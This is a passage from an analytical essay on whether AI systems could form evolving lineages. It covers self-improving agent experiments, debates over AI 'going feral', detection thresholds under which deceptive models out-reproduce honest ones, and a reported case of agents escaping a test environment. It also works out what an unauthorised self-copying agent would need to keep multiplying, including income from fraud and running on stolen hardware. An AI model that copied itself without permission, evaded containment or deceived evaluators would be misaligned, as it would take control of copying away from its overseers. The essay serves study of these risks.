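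On the remaining route, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey argued in 2023 that this would require only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's and social rules that make people carry the devices. Human–AI pairs would then differ in ways their offspring inherited, and selection could favour pairs whose members depended more on each other. Eventually the pairs might no longer need the rules. Parents already hand down devices, subscriptions and data, though not by any fixed rule.

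Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces the new component itself instead of joining with a separate lineage. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for one. In 2023 he described some human–AI transitions as "imminently realizable" and worried that someone might engineer them for malevolent purposes. A government could quickly write rules for such a transition, but adaptation by natural selection would take much longer. Suppose 1% of families use a type of AI that gives them 10% more surviving children than everyone else. If all their children inherit it, that type would reach half the population in about 48 generations, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation.

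AI models are also replaced too quickly for a child to usefully inherit one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it 21 months later. At that rate, a single human generation would span about 14 models. A parent would have to pass on settings, memories and instructions that worked with many models, which is roughly what agent files are.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could lead to such a transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, including AI's influence on whom people choose as partners and which careers they pursue, and people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. These signs show dependence but not joint reproduction. People also depend on electricity, but children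 don't inherit a particular power supply from their parents. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that Rainey's later paper sets out how to recognise a transition and doesn't predict that one will happen. Such a unit might not have a single mind, and Shi (2026) treats that as a separate question in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*.

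### Businesses with descendants

Businesses could avoid the delay of human generations. Rainey points out that businesses already vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. A successful firm usually grows instead. Its rivals may imitate it, but they can copy only what they observe, and much of what makes the firm work lies in the habits and knowledge of its staff.

AI could make that knowledge portable. A repair company, for example, might use an AI system to set prices, train new workers, schedule jobs and record what has gone wrong. If the owners copy the system to another city, where it recruits and trains a new staff, the second company will resemble the first in ways that affect its profits. If the second company does well, the owners can copy its version of the system, including whatever it has learned, to a third city. Rainey argues that markets would then favour the combinations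 of business and AI that most reliably produced similar descendants. They might also favour employees who follow the system's decisions.

Franchises already work partly like this, but they copy a manual instead of an AI system. An AI system could carry over far more detail and keep revising it, so offspring might resemble their parents more closely. However, firms usually avoid creating close copies of themselves because the copies would compete for the same customers. Owners have less reason to limit copying if they own the new firm or it serves a different city.

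On the six points, such a business would resemble an agent more than an animal. Its offspring would inherit files, the owners would do the copying, and customers would largely decide what survived. But the staff would not share its reproductive fate, because a new firm would recruit its workers locally, whereas an animal's offspring inherit their cells from a parent. If the AI supplier withdrew the model, the firm might lose much of what it had inherited, unless its records worked with another model.

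### Tumours that spread and partners that shrink

Rainey uses transmissible cancers to show that a part of an organism can become a separate lineage. Dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish get cancers whose living cells pass from one animal to another. Over many generations, these tumours have accumulated mutations and evolved by natural selection, becoming Darwinian populations that harm their hosts.

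AI likewise comes from within human society and might escape the controls on it. Rainey doesn't think this is inevitable, because the cheats that made no glue in his group's bacterial mats became the mats' offspring. The comparison with cancer is weak in one respect, because a tumour cell inherits everything it needs to divide and only has to avoid the body's controls and reach a new host. An AI agent would have to escape control and also obtain a computer, a model and money.

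Mitochondria, which have lost most of their genes and are controlled by the cell's nucleus, illustrate what could happen to the weaker partner in a union. Rainey argues that people could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. In the 2025 article's version, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute, thinks such a change need not be threatening, because earlier transitions reduced their members' autonomy but produced more stable forms of organisation. The history of mitochondria shows that the partner that starts a union need not control it, but it doesn't make a human–AI union more likely.

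### Do training and human choice rule out natural selection?

A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objects that AI systems don't evolve by natural selection. Developers shape them by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors or raise its score. Copying the finished weights introduces almost no errors, so selection has no random mutations to act on. On this view, the best way to predict the next model is to study its developers' goals.

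An equation devised by the population geneticist George Price separates selection from changes made during copying. If z is a trait, w is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and a bar means an average, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second measures how offspring differ from their parents. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a permissive licence and the other 50 have a restrictive one. If each permissive model leaves three offspring, each restrictive model leaves one, and all offspring keep their parent's licence, the permissive share rises from 50% to 75% entirely through selection. Now suppose every model leaves two offspring, but people switch half the offspring of the restrictive models to a permissive licence. The permissive share again rises to 75%, but this time the increase comes entirely from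 the licence changes, not from selection.

Laufer and colleagues' finding that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parents suggests that the second term is large for open models, at least for the labels they studied. The objection is therefore serious for weights, but weaker for texts that thousands of people copy with no common plan. A chatbot might deliberately write a text that will spread, but it can't foresee everything that affects how people respond. Another participant in the discussion compared this to traditional cooking methods, which spread because they worked, even though the cooks often didn't know why.

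If the objection is right, people should expect AI lineages to change in the directions their designers choose, and should worry less about traits that nobody intended. A well-designed agent with its own copying machinery could still multiply without evolving, just as a single clone of a weed can cover a field.

### Selection without reproduction

A different objection is that the search for reproducing units may be too narrow. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* that selection needs variation, differences in fitness and some stability in the population over time. Offspring that resemble their parents can provide that stability, but so can the environment. They call this stability "memory" and treat it as a property of the whole population.

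A simulation tested the idea with two types of unit, A and B, which the environment produced at random. Neither type could reproduce, and regular extinctions removed every unit. While it existed, each A changed its surroundings so that they would produce more As later, and the change outlasted the extinctions. The environment initially produced Bs at twice the rate of As. When resources were unlimited and Bs lacked a similar ability, As still made up 83% of the population after two extinctions.

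In another version, resources were limited, Bs lasted twice as long as As, and only one of 100 locations produced As at the start. During each extinction, a unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring location instead of disappearing. As became the majority type after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced the Bs after 35. But when Bs could also change their surroundings, half as effectively as As, the Bs' longer life let the two types coexist in similar numbers.

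A sceptic could reply that the model still involves a form of reproduction. When an A moves to a new location and makes it produce more As, the first location has in effect founded a second one like itself. Papale and colleagues partly accept this, suggesting that such locations could be forerunners of things that reproduce. Their simpler version, with a single location, is harder to explain this way. But the programmers defined both types in advance and included no mutations, so the model shows how one existing type can replace another, but not how a complex new type could arise.

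Chatbot personas fit this model better than they fit ordinary descent. Every conversation ends, like the extinctions in the simulation. But users post what the characters write, and Lopez found that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to reach the training data of later models. If those models then produced similar characters more readily, the type would have become more common even though no conversation descended from another. No one has shown that this happened with Spiral Personas, and their decline after GPT-4o is some evidence against a strong effect. Developers can interrupt this process by removing such text from the training data.

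If Papale and colleagues are right, Rainey's persistent AI systems could undergo selection even though they leave no offspring. A regulator who looked only for systems that copy themselves would miss this selection. Rainey's systems would still not be Darwinian individuals, because their surroundings would produce each new one and no parent would pass on its parts as a unit.

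## Could AI lineages take over their own selection from people?

An agent that makes several versions of itself, tests them and copies the best one is breeding its own line, as a farmer breeds cattle. Natural selection then acts on that line, because its surroundings affect whether it survives and spreads. The agent's tests may be a poor predictor of that outcome.

Suppose two agents sell the same service. Every month, each makes altered versions of its files, tests them and copies the version that scores best. The first agent scores its versions on careful work, the second on how much customers pay. If the two lines of copies start at the same size, and the first shrinks by 10% a month while the second grows by 20%, the second will outnumber the first by about 32 to one after a year. Neither agent chose this outcome, even though each chose its own successors, because natural selection favoured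 the line whose criterion suited the market.

Software that evolves in a laboratory usually undergoes only artificial selection, as in breeding. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, for example, describes such experiments with robots as models of artificial selection. An AI system could take over part of the breeder's work by running tests that people wrote, or all of it by writing the tests too.

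### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents rewrite their own software. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change on a benchmark. The system repeats four steps.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
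|---|---|---|
| Archive | The system stores every agent that runs and can still edit code, starting with a single agent | The researchers, through a fixed rule |
| Parent choice | The system picks an agent at random, favouring high scores and few children | The researchers, through a fixed rule |
| Code change | The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a new agent | The agent, using a language model and instructions that the researchers supplied |
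| Benchmark | The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and up to 200 if it does well | The researchers, who chose the tasks and the pass marks |

People controlled copying and selection, while the agents supplied the variation. The agents could change only the software around the language model, not its weights.

The rule for choosing parents even works against the usual effect of natural selection, in which a type that leaves many offspring tends to take over. In a simplified version, an agent's weight in the draw is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues lowered the weight of agents with many children because a mediocre agent sometimes contains an idea that proves useful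 several generations later. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in score.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had, for instance, given themselves more precise editing tools and begun making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The improvements were in the agent framework and did not depend on one model. When the researchers put a newer language model into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model.

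Two comparisons tested whether the design mattered. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed, which suggests that later agents had become better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

A successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine gave the agents control over more of the process. In the original, researchers had written the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that an agent can edit. The new system matched the earlier one's gains in coding and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Agents that had evolved on those two tasks were then good at producing graders for Olympiad-level mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part of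 the agent that writes modifications, which suggests that the system had learned something general about improving agents.

According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), an agent may revise how it makes changes but may not alter the evaluator. The main experiments also used a fixed rule for choosing parents, although Zhang and colleagues report preliminary attempts to let the system improve that rule. They add that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

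One practical reason to keep the evaluator fixed is that an agent that could rewrite its own test could get full marks by making the test trivial. It would then choose successors almost at random, and only the surroundings would separate good versions from bad ones. A lineage that took over its whole selection machinery would need some way to ensure its tests still measured quality, or it would stop selecting successors effectively.

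### When people control only the resources

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a world in which programs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each line gets. The possible programs form an endless branching tree, and no program ever comes round again. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

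where f_m is the fitness of program m, meaning the resources people give to its descendants, and Q_nm is the probability that m designs n. People set f. The programs determine Q.

A program's own fitness matters little in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. After five generations A's line is still larger, by about 20 to 16, but after six B's line has overtaken it, and A's share keeps shrinking towards zero. Harris calls the long-run growth factor, here 1.5 for A and 2 for B, the lineage exponent. People who reward the best program of the moment may therefore favour a line that others will outgrow.

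Fitness also may not rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, people can only divide resources among the programs that result. Harris shows that average fitness will approach the highest value any program can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of leaving a locked copy, which then produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies of good programs keep multiplying even if those programs' other descendants are worse. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar effect because it keeps every working agent available as a parent.

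High fitness is only as good as the criterion behind it. Harris splits fitness into two parts,

f = f_u(usefulness) + f_d(deception)

where the second part is whatever a program gains by misleading its evaluators. If a program can reach the maximum of both, evolution under the locking condition drives both to their maximum. The outcome can be worse if they conflict. Suppose an honest program can earn at most 80 points for usefulness, while a deceptive one can earn 70 for usefulness and 20 for deception. The deceptive one wins by 90 to 80, and people lose ten points of real usefulness.

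Harris concludes that it may help to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This removes f_d because there is no longer anyone to deceive. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing what the test's designers wanted, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The proposal also works best for qualities that a computer can score. Honesty and restraint are harder to score, and a lineage bred only on what is easy to measure could lose them even if nobody selected against them.

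The model leaves out communication between programs, merging of their code, and programs that adjust their designs to the way people behave. It also assumes that people always control the resources. It can therefore describe what happens when people hand over the design of successors, but not how people might lose control of copying.

### Hendrycks and the case for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition could cause that loss. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. He argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

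Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions. He argues that AI agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers reuse code and training data and imitate successful rivals. Some designs will also spread faster than others. He expects firms to check their agents less and less, because firms that supervise every decision will lose to those that don't.

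For the second premise, he compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will adopt agents like it. An agent can also spread by merely appearing useful. This corresponds to f_d in Harris's model, with customers as the evaluators.

The first premise is easy to accept because Lewontin's conditions are weak. The second needs more support. Breaking the law without getting caught is an advantage only if customers, courts and regulators fail to impose penalties that outweigh the gain, and Hendrycks assumes in his example that they often fail to.

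### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich dispute the step from one premise to the other. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too, and many dogs are meek. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so aggression lowered fitness.

Boudry and Friederich explain the difference using Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian along several scales, such as how faithful the copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own features. In the clearest Darwinian cases, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps. AI evolution is a less typical case because developers borrow ideas from rivals and make large planned changes. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting. Blind selection favors whatever spreads,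 whereas an intelligent selector can favor obedience.

They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, as in the breeder regime, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, nearly all AI is still domesticated. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. For example, an army could breed AI weapons to be lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

Market competition does not change Boudry and Friederich's conclusion. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate them. They make a similar case for nuclear power. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses and that its workings are harder to understand, which makes it harder to regulate.

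The airline example supports them only where buyers can recognise harm. A crash is public and investigators usually find its cause, but a customer may never learn that an AI system gave subtly bad advice or skipped a necessary step. How often buyers and regulators can tell a safe system from one that only looks safe is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between fields such as software repair and financial advice.

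Boudry and Friederich also argue that a self-improving AI would plan its own evolution, so its selection would be no blinder than a human breeder's. That is true within a single lineage but not between lineages, as the example of two agents selling the same service shows. If many self-directing lineages competed without human control, those whose plans happened to favour spreading would become more common, however carefully each one planned. Foresight could prevent this only if the lineages could predict the result and agree to avoid it.

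### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

In a PNAS paper on evolvable AI published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call the comparison with domestication false reassurance. Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Quillette published a version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and PNAS published a condensed version as a letter in July.

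The three scientists' main objection is that AI developers select for a different kind of trait than farmers do. Farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether an animal can escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely by being cleverer than them. According to a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape.

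Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Developers improved them over decades until they far surpassed the best human players, and they have not become harder to control. In his view, a drive to dominate has to be programmed by someone or produced by blind selection over thousands of generations, and does not come with intelligence.

Both comparisons are imperfect. Breeders have selected animals for tameness as well as for milk, and AI developers likewise select for obedience. A chess program can only choose moves, which would not help it get out of a computer. An escape would require skill at programming.

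The release's claim has two parts, ability and inclination, which can move in opposite directions. If an agent tries to escape at one opportunity in 1,000 and 1% of its attempts succeed, it escapes at one opportunity in 100,000. If its successor tries only a tenth as often but succeeds half the time, the successor escapes at five opportunities in 100,000. Control could therefore weaken even if Boudry is right that greater intelligence brings no greater wish to escape. Researchers can measure both rates in tests, so this disagreement is largely empirical.

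### Many breeders

The three scientists also say that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. When anyone can download a model's weights or copy an agent's files, many users, hobbyists and competitors select among the variants. The scientists think this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may breed a model to be docile, but a platform may then select the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select those that are good at attacking computers.

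Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still selection by people. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from the separate choices of thousands of people, often without a thought of being breeders, and not from a central programme. Those people wanted different things, so they produced many kinds of dog, and he expects the same variety of aims to make a single selfish type of AI less likely. If criminals breed a harmful AI, the harm comes from their intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

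The two sides disagree partly about words. They agree that users could breed harmful AI but differ over whether to call the result selfish. The three scientists ask who was controlling whom when people bred stronger cannabis. Boudry finds such talk redundant, since the wishes of growers and smokers already explain what happened.

The argument from variety can be tested against evidence. Different breeders can still push in the same direction if they share a need, as Laufer and colleagues found with fine-tuners and permissive licences. Users might similarly all want agents that keep running when a supplier fails. Each user's preference would be harmless on its own, but together these preferences would produce agents that are harder to shut down.

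There is also a tension with the earlier paper, in which Boudry and Friederich wrote that AI stays domesticated only if decisions about which systems to copy and which to discard follow some overall plan. Open models meet their looser standard, because a person controls each act of copying, but not this stricter one, because nobody plans for the population as a whole.

Boudry makes a stronger case than the three scientists about the Darwin Gödel Machine. They offer it as a sign that AI development is moving towards open-ended evolution. He points out that success on benchmarks chosen by people largely determines which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. The system's exploration is open-ended, but the researchers control every part of the selection process.

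### Would containment breed resistance?

Domesticated animals and plants can return to the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of those that have, notes that breeding can leave them poorly suited to life there, but many survive anyway. AI agents that developers have adapted to run on rented models and customers' accounts might also struggle at first on their own. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or deliberate release.

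Both sides expect such systems to be hard to eliminate. Antibiotics kill the susceptible bacteria first and leave resistant ones to multiply. The three scientists argue that any imperfect control on evolving AI will likewise select for systems that can evade it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 990 ordinary agents and 10 evasive ones are at large. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary type and half of the evasive type, and the survivors triple in number before the next sweep. The total falls from 1,000 to about 45, then to 23, and then rises to 34, nearly all of them evasive. If each sweep instead removed 70% of the evasive type, that type would shrink by a tenth every time, and the whole population would eventually die out even though selection still favoured evasion. Containment can therefore succeed without being perfect, but in this example each sweep has to remove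 more than two-thirds of even the most evasive type, and defenders have to keep achieving this as new types appear.

Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses have circulated for decades, and some can alter their own code, but defenders have caught up each time before the viruses infected every computer. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and that obedient AI systems would help hunt the feral ones.

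The history of malware is weaker evidence than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because the viruses have no source of variation, although they reproduce at different rates. New versions mostly come from programmers, who need time and can be arrested. An AI agent that could rewrite itself would not have to wait for a programmer. Defenders would have better tools too, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster, and we can't tell that from the record of ordinary viruses. A parasite can also do great damage without exterminating its host. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of much cleverer animals.

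### The July exchange

In their reply to the letter, Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, because they cannot understand its inner workings. Such testing easily misses rare failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A million tasks in ordinary use would produce about 100 failures.

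Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is a risk but denies that it is new. For thousands of years people bred dogs by their looks and behaviour, knowing nothing about genes. This precedent shows that breeding can work without such knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because one bad dog can do only limited harm, while a developer may run the same flawed model in millions of places at once. Harris's model leads to the same worry, because even when average fitness approaches its maximum, a small chance of one catastrophic program can outweigh everything else.

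The two sides disagree more deeply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that a deceptive AI can gain leverage over people, which might help it copy itself with variation and so make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry replies that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings, for example, leaves more offspring if they fool predators. In Boudry's view, a language model in use gains no such benefit, so its apparent deception only imitates the deceptive people in its training data. Developers who notice this behavior train it away, which makes it a disadvantage.

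Whether deception is a disadvantage depends on how often developers notice it. Suppose a deceptive model gets 10% more copies than an honest one if it escapes detection, and none if it is caught. If the probability of being caught is d, it gets an average of 1.1 × (1 − d) copies for every copy of the honest model, so deception spreads if d is below about 9%. Boudry's argument therefore requires developers to catch at least one deceptive model in eleven. That threshold rises if undetected deception yields more copies, or if developers retrain the models they catch and some of the deceptive tendency survives. Measuring these quantities would do more to settle whether deception is a disadvantage than determining whether a model truly intends to deceive.

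Commenters on Boudry's post objected that an agent can cause harm without having a stake in its own survival. Two cited an incident in which, by one commenter's account, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. If that account is accurate, the agents escaped control without having been selected to escape. This fits Boudry's framework, in which domesticated systems can be dangerous, but it also means that proving AI is domesticated would do little to reassure anyone.

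The remaining dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, and no experiment can settle it. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for delaying nuclear power and Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and says these delays led to deaths or poor health. He accepts that a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophes might be reasonable.

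### Who would keep which function?

The abstract of the April paper, as The Living Library reprinted it, proposes gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and reshaping selection pressures to put deception and loss of control at a disadvantage. These proposals mainly concern copying, variation and selection, respectively.

Gating replication would keep people in control of copying. The three scientists want control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete. A developer already has that control over weights that never leave its servers. Nobody can regain it over weights already published, and agent files are too small for anyone to block their transfer. It is more practical to control what a copy needs in order to run. A hosting company could refuse to start a new server for an agent until a named person approved it, and a model company could do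 the same for new accounts. BobClaw could still write out its files, but the second agent would not start until Alice approved it.

Treating variants as genetic material would mainly affect variation and inheritance. Biologists keep records of dangerous strains and restrict who may hold or modify them. An equivalent rule for AI might require a record of each variant's parents and the changes made to it, and permission for risky changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine already keeps such a record in an archive that lets researchers trace every modification. This rule would be far harder to apply to the models on Hugging Face, or to agents that edit their own files. People would often learn what had varied without being able to control it.

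If developers changed the selection pressures on AI models, people would still set the criteria. Developers could discard models they catch deceiving evaluators, or follow Harris and reward only what a computer can score. But these criteria affect only the copies that people choose among. An agent copying itself onto stolen accounts would face different pressures, which would soon shape its descendants instead.

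Copying is therefore the most important function for people to control. They can let agents design changes and even choose among them, as long as no version can multiply without permission. If people lose control of copying in some lineages, their rules about variation and selection will apply only to the lineages they still control.

Absolute control would probably end the publication of open weights, and by Boudry's reasoning the lost benefits would have to count against it. Regulators would also need to know which systems to restrict, which is why Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. Boudry supports a narrower ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Under such a ban, Alice and millions of other users could still approve new copies one at a time. Boudry would regard these users as breeders, but the three scientists would ask how many of them read each request before approving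 it.

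## What would an AI lineage have to earn to keep multiplying?

An agent that copies itself without permission needs a steady supply of computing power to keep running, and more to run the copy. Computing power usually has to be bought, so the agent must earn more than it costs to run, for long enough to pay for a copy before something stops it.

### The net reproduction number

The net reproduction number is the average number of working copies one agent leaves before it stops. A lineage grows only if this number exceeds one. If an agent spends its whole surplus on copies, then

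net reproduction number = (daily income − daily running cost) × expected lifetime in days / cost of starting a copy

Suppose an agent earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run and needs $200 to start a copy. If it lasts 30 days, it saves $300 and leaves 1.5 copies on average. If it lasts only 15 days, it saves $150 and leaves 0.75 copies on average, so the lineage dies out even though every agent in it earns more than it costs to run.

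*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for AI systems that support themselves and persist by copying. Their expected income must cover running costs, including the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and the lineage must start new copies faster than others take them down. The formula combines these conditions by dividing the average time before shutdown by the time an agent needs to save for a copy. If a copy costs $200, an agent with $10 a day to spare can afford one every 20 days. If shutdown comes after 30 days on average, the agent leaves 30/20, or 1.5, copies. An agent that only breaks even meets the first condition but leaves no copies because it has no money to spare.

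The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change.

| Change | Daily income | Daily running cost | Cost of a copy | Lifetime | Net reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $50 | $200 | 30 days | 1.5 |
| Shutdowns come twice as often | $60 | $50 | $200 | 15 days | 0.75 |
| Copies cost twice as much to start | $60 | $50 | $400 | 30 days | 0.75 |
| Customers pay 10% less | $54 | $50 | $200 | 30 days | 0.6 |
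| Running costs fall 10% | $60 | $45 | $200 | 30 days | 2.25 |
| Income and running costs both halve | $30 | $25 | $200 | 30 days | 0.75 |

Because the surplus is a small difference between two larger numbers, a 10% cut in what customers pay removes 60% of it. Cheaper computing increases the surplus, but only while the agent can keep its old prices. In the last row, customers get the whole benefit of cheaper computing, and the lineage goes from growing to shrinking. It would return to 1.5 if the cost of starting a copy also halved.

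The formula overstates the net reproduction number in two ways. First, it assumes that no savings are lost, but an agent needs 20 days to save for its first copy. If shutdown is equally likely every day and destroys the savings, about half the agents are shut down before they can afford a copy, and the average number of copies per agent falls from 1.5 to about 1.06. Second, the formula assumes that copies earn money from their first day. If each copy waited four days for a customer, its parent would have to cover another $200 of running costs, and only 26 of the 30 days would bring in a surplus. The net reproduction number would then be 0.65.

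### Who keeps the surplus?

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the money that copies earn. Each copy can keep its own wallet, all copies can share one wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and pay the developer a share of its surplus. A shared wallet protects savings when one copy stops, but the developer can end the lineage by emptying the wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first.

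Such payments slow reproduction. In the illustration, a developer who took a third of the surplus would reduce the net reproduction number to exactly 1, and taking 40% would reduce it to 0.9. If many lineages competed, those whose owners took less would multiply faster, so most of the population would eventually be agents that paid their owners little, even if no agent had tried to break free.

An agent that runs out of money can sometimes be revived. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that keep their money and files on a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers maintain together. Such an agent freezes when it cannot pay, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. Freezing can delay extinction during a bad period, but it adds nothing to the surplus because a frozen agent earns nothing. The agent's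 old model and tools may also have disappeared by the time someone revives it.

### Carrying capacity and competition

A lineage that grows will eventually run short of customers. Ecologists call the largest population that an environment can sustain its carrying capacity. Suppose customers spend D dollars a day on work that agents do, and the agents share it equally. Each agent must earn its running cost C plus enough to replace itself once in its lifetime T, at a start-up cost of S. The carrying capacity is then

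K = D / (C + S/T)

With C at $50, S at $200 and T at 30 days, an agent needs to earn about $56.67 a day. If customers spend $60,000 a day in total, 1,000 agents earn $60 each and still multiply, but growth stops at about 1,059 agents. At 1,200 agents, each earns only its $50 running cost and can't pay for a replacement.

This calculation leaves out competitors that don't reproduce. If anyone can rent the same model, an ordinary company can offer the same work. The company also needs a profit, but it doesn't have to replace its agents after every shutdown, so it can charge less than $56.67. Customers can also rent the model themselves. Competition therefore pushes the price of the work towards the $50 a day it costs to run the agent. At a price of $51 a day, the lineage's net reproduction number is 0.15.

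Prices don't always fall so far, because real businesses also earn money from their reputation, their customers' habits and their location. Copies can't easily share these advantages. A copy that trades under a new name has no reputation, while one that uses its parent's name may lose its accounts when its parent does.

A lineage could also gain a surplus by using computing power more efficiently than its rivals. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal et al., 2026) gave AI agents 12 hours to write software for running a large open model on four GPUs. It then replayed recorded requests from coding agents and credited the software, at fixed prices, for the work it completed. Software written by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 earned a simulated $11.52 per GPU-hour, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a standard human-written program.

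If computing made up half of the $50 running cost in the illustration, the same improvement would save about $7 a day and raise the net reproduction number from 1.5 to 2.6. The gain would probably not last, because anyone else who can rent Opus 5.5 can ask it for similar software. Zhou and colleagues also supplied the requests, so their result shows that AI can lower the cost of the work but not that it can find customers.

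### Surpluses that competition doesn't remove

Crime is one way to avoid price competition, because most companies won't enter the market. But it draws the attention of police, banks and security firms, which shortens an agent's life. An agent that made $90 a day illegally, with the same costs, would have a surplus of $40 a day and need to last more than five days to leave more than one copy.

Stolen or idle hardware helps by lowering an agent's running costs. If someone else paid for the computer and the agent's costs fell to $10 a day, it could sell a day's work for $50 and keep $40. Rivals that pay for their own computers would make no profit at that price. The agent would have the same five days before the owner's attention became a problem. Hardware that an owner has forgotten, or lends willingly, could support an agent for longer.

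An owner can also fund copies that would never earn enough to cover their costs. People already keep unprofitable businesses running because they are hopeful or curious, and agents make this cheap. *Robot Money and the Financial System for AI* describes Polsia, a platform with 4,000 companies run by AI agents. Owners pay $50 a month plus 20% of the business's revenue. If all 4,000 pay, subscriptions bring in $2.4 million of Polsia's $3.5 million in annual recurring revenue. Even if the other $1.1 million all came from the 20% share, the average company would take in only about $115 a month. Polsia can grow as long as new owners keep signing up, whether or not the companies make money.

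In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether agents outside human control could build up a large population. It estimated that 5% of the market for email fraud against businesses would bring the agents hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents would have trouble buying specialised processors in their own name, but METR thought they might get round the checks or buy gaming GPUs, which it estimated made up about 10% of the computing power then used to run models.

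At the illustration's $56.67 a day per agent, every $100 million a year would support about 4,800 agents. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population, but it gave rogue replication lower priority as a threshold for concern. The threat required developers to release or lose control of capable enough models, agents to gain resources efficiently at a large scale, and their numbers to give bad actors a real advantage. The 5% share was an assumption, and agents would have to compete with human criminals for it while banks and police responded to both.

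### Spore.fun

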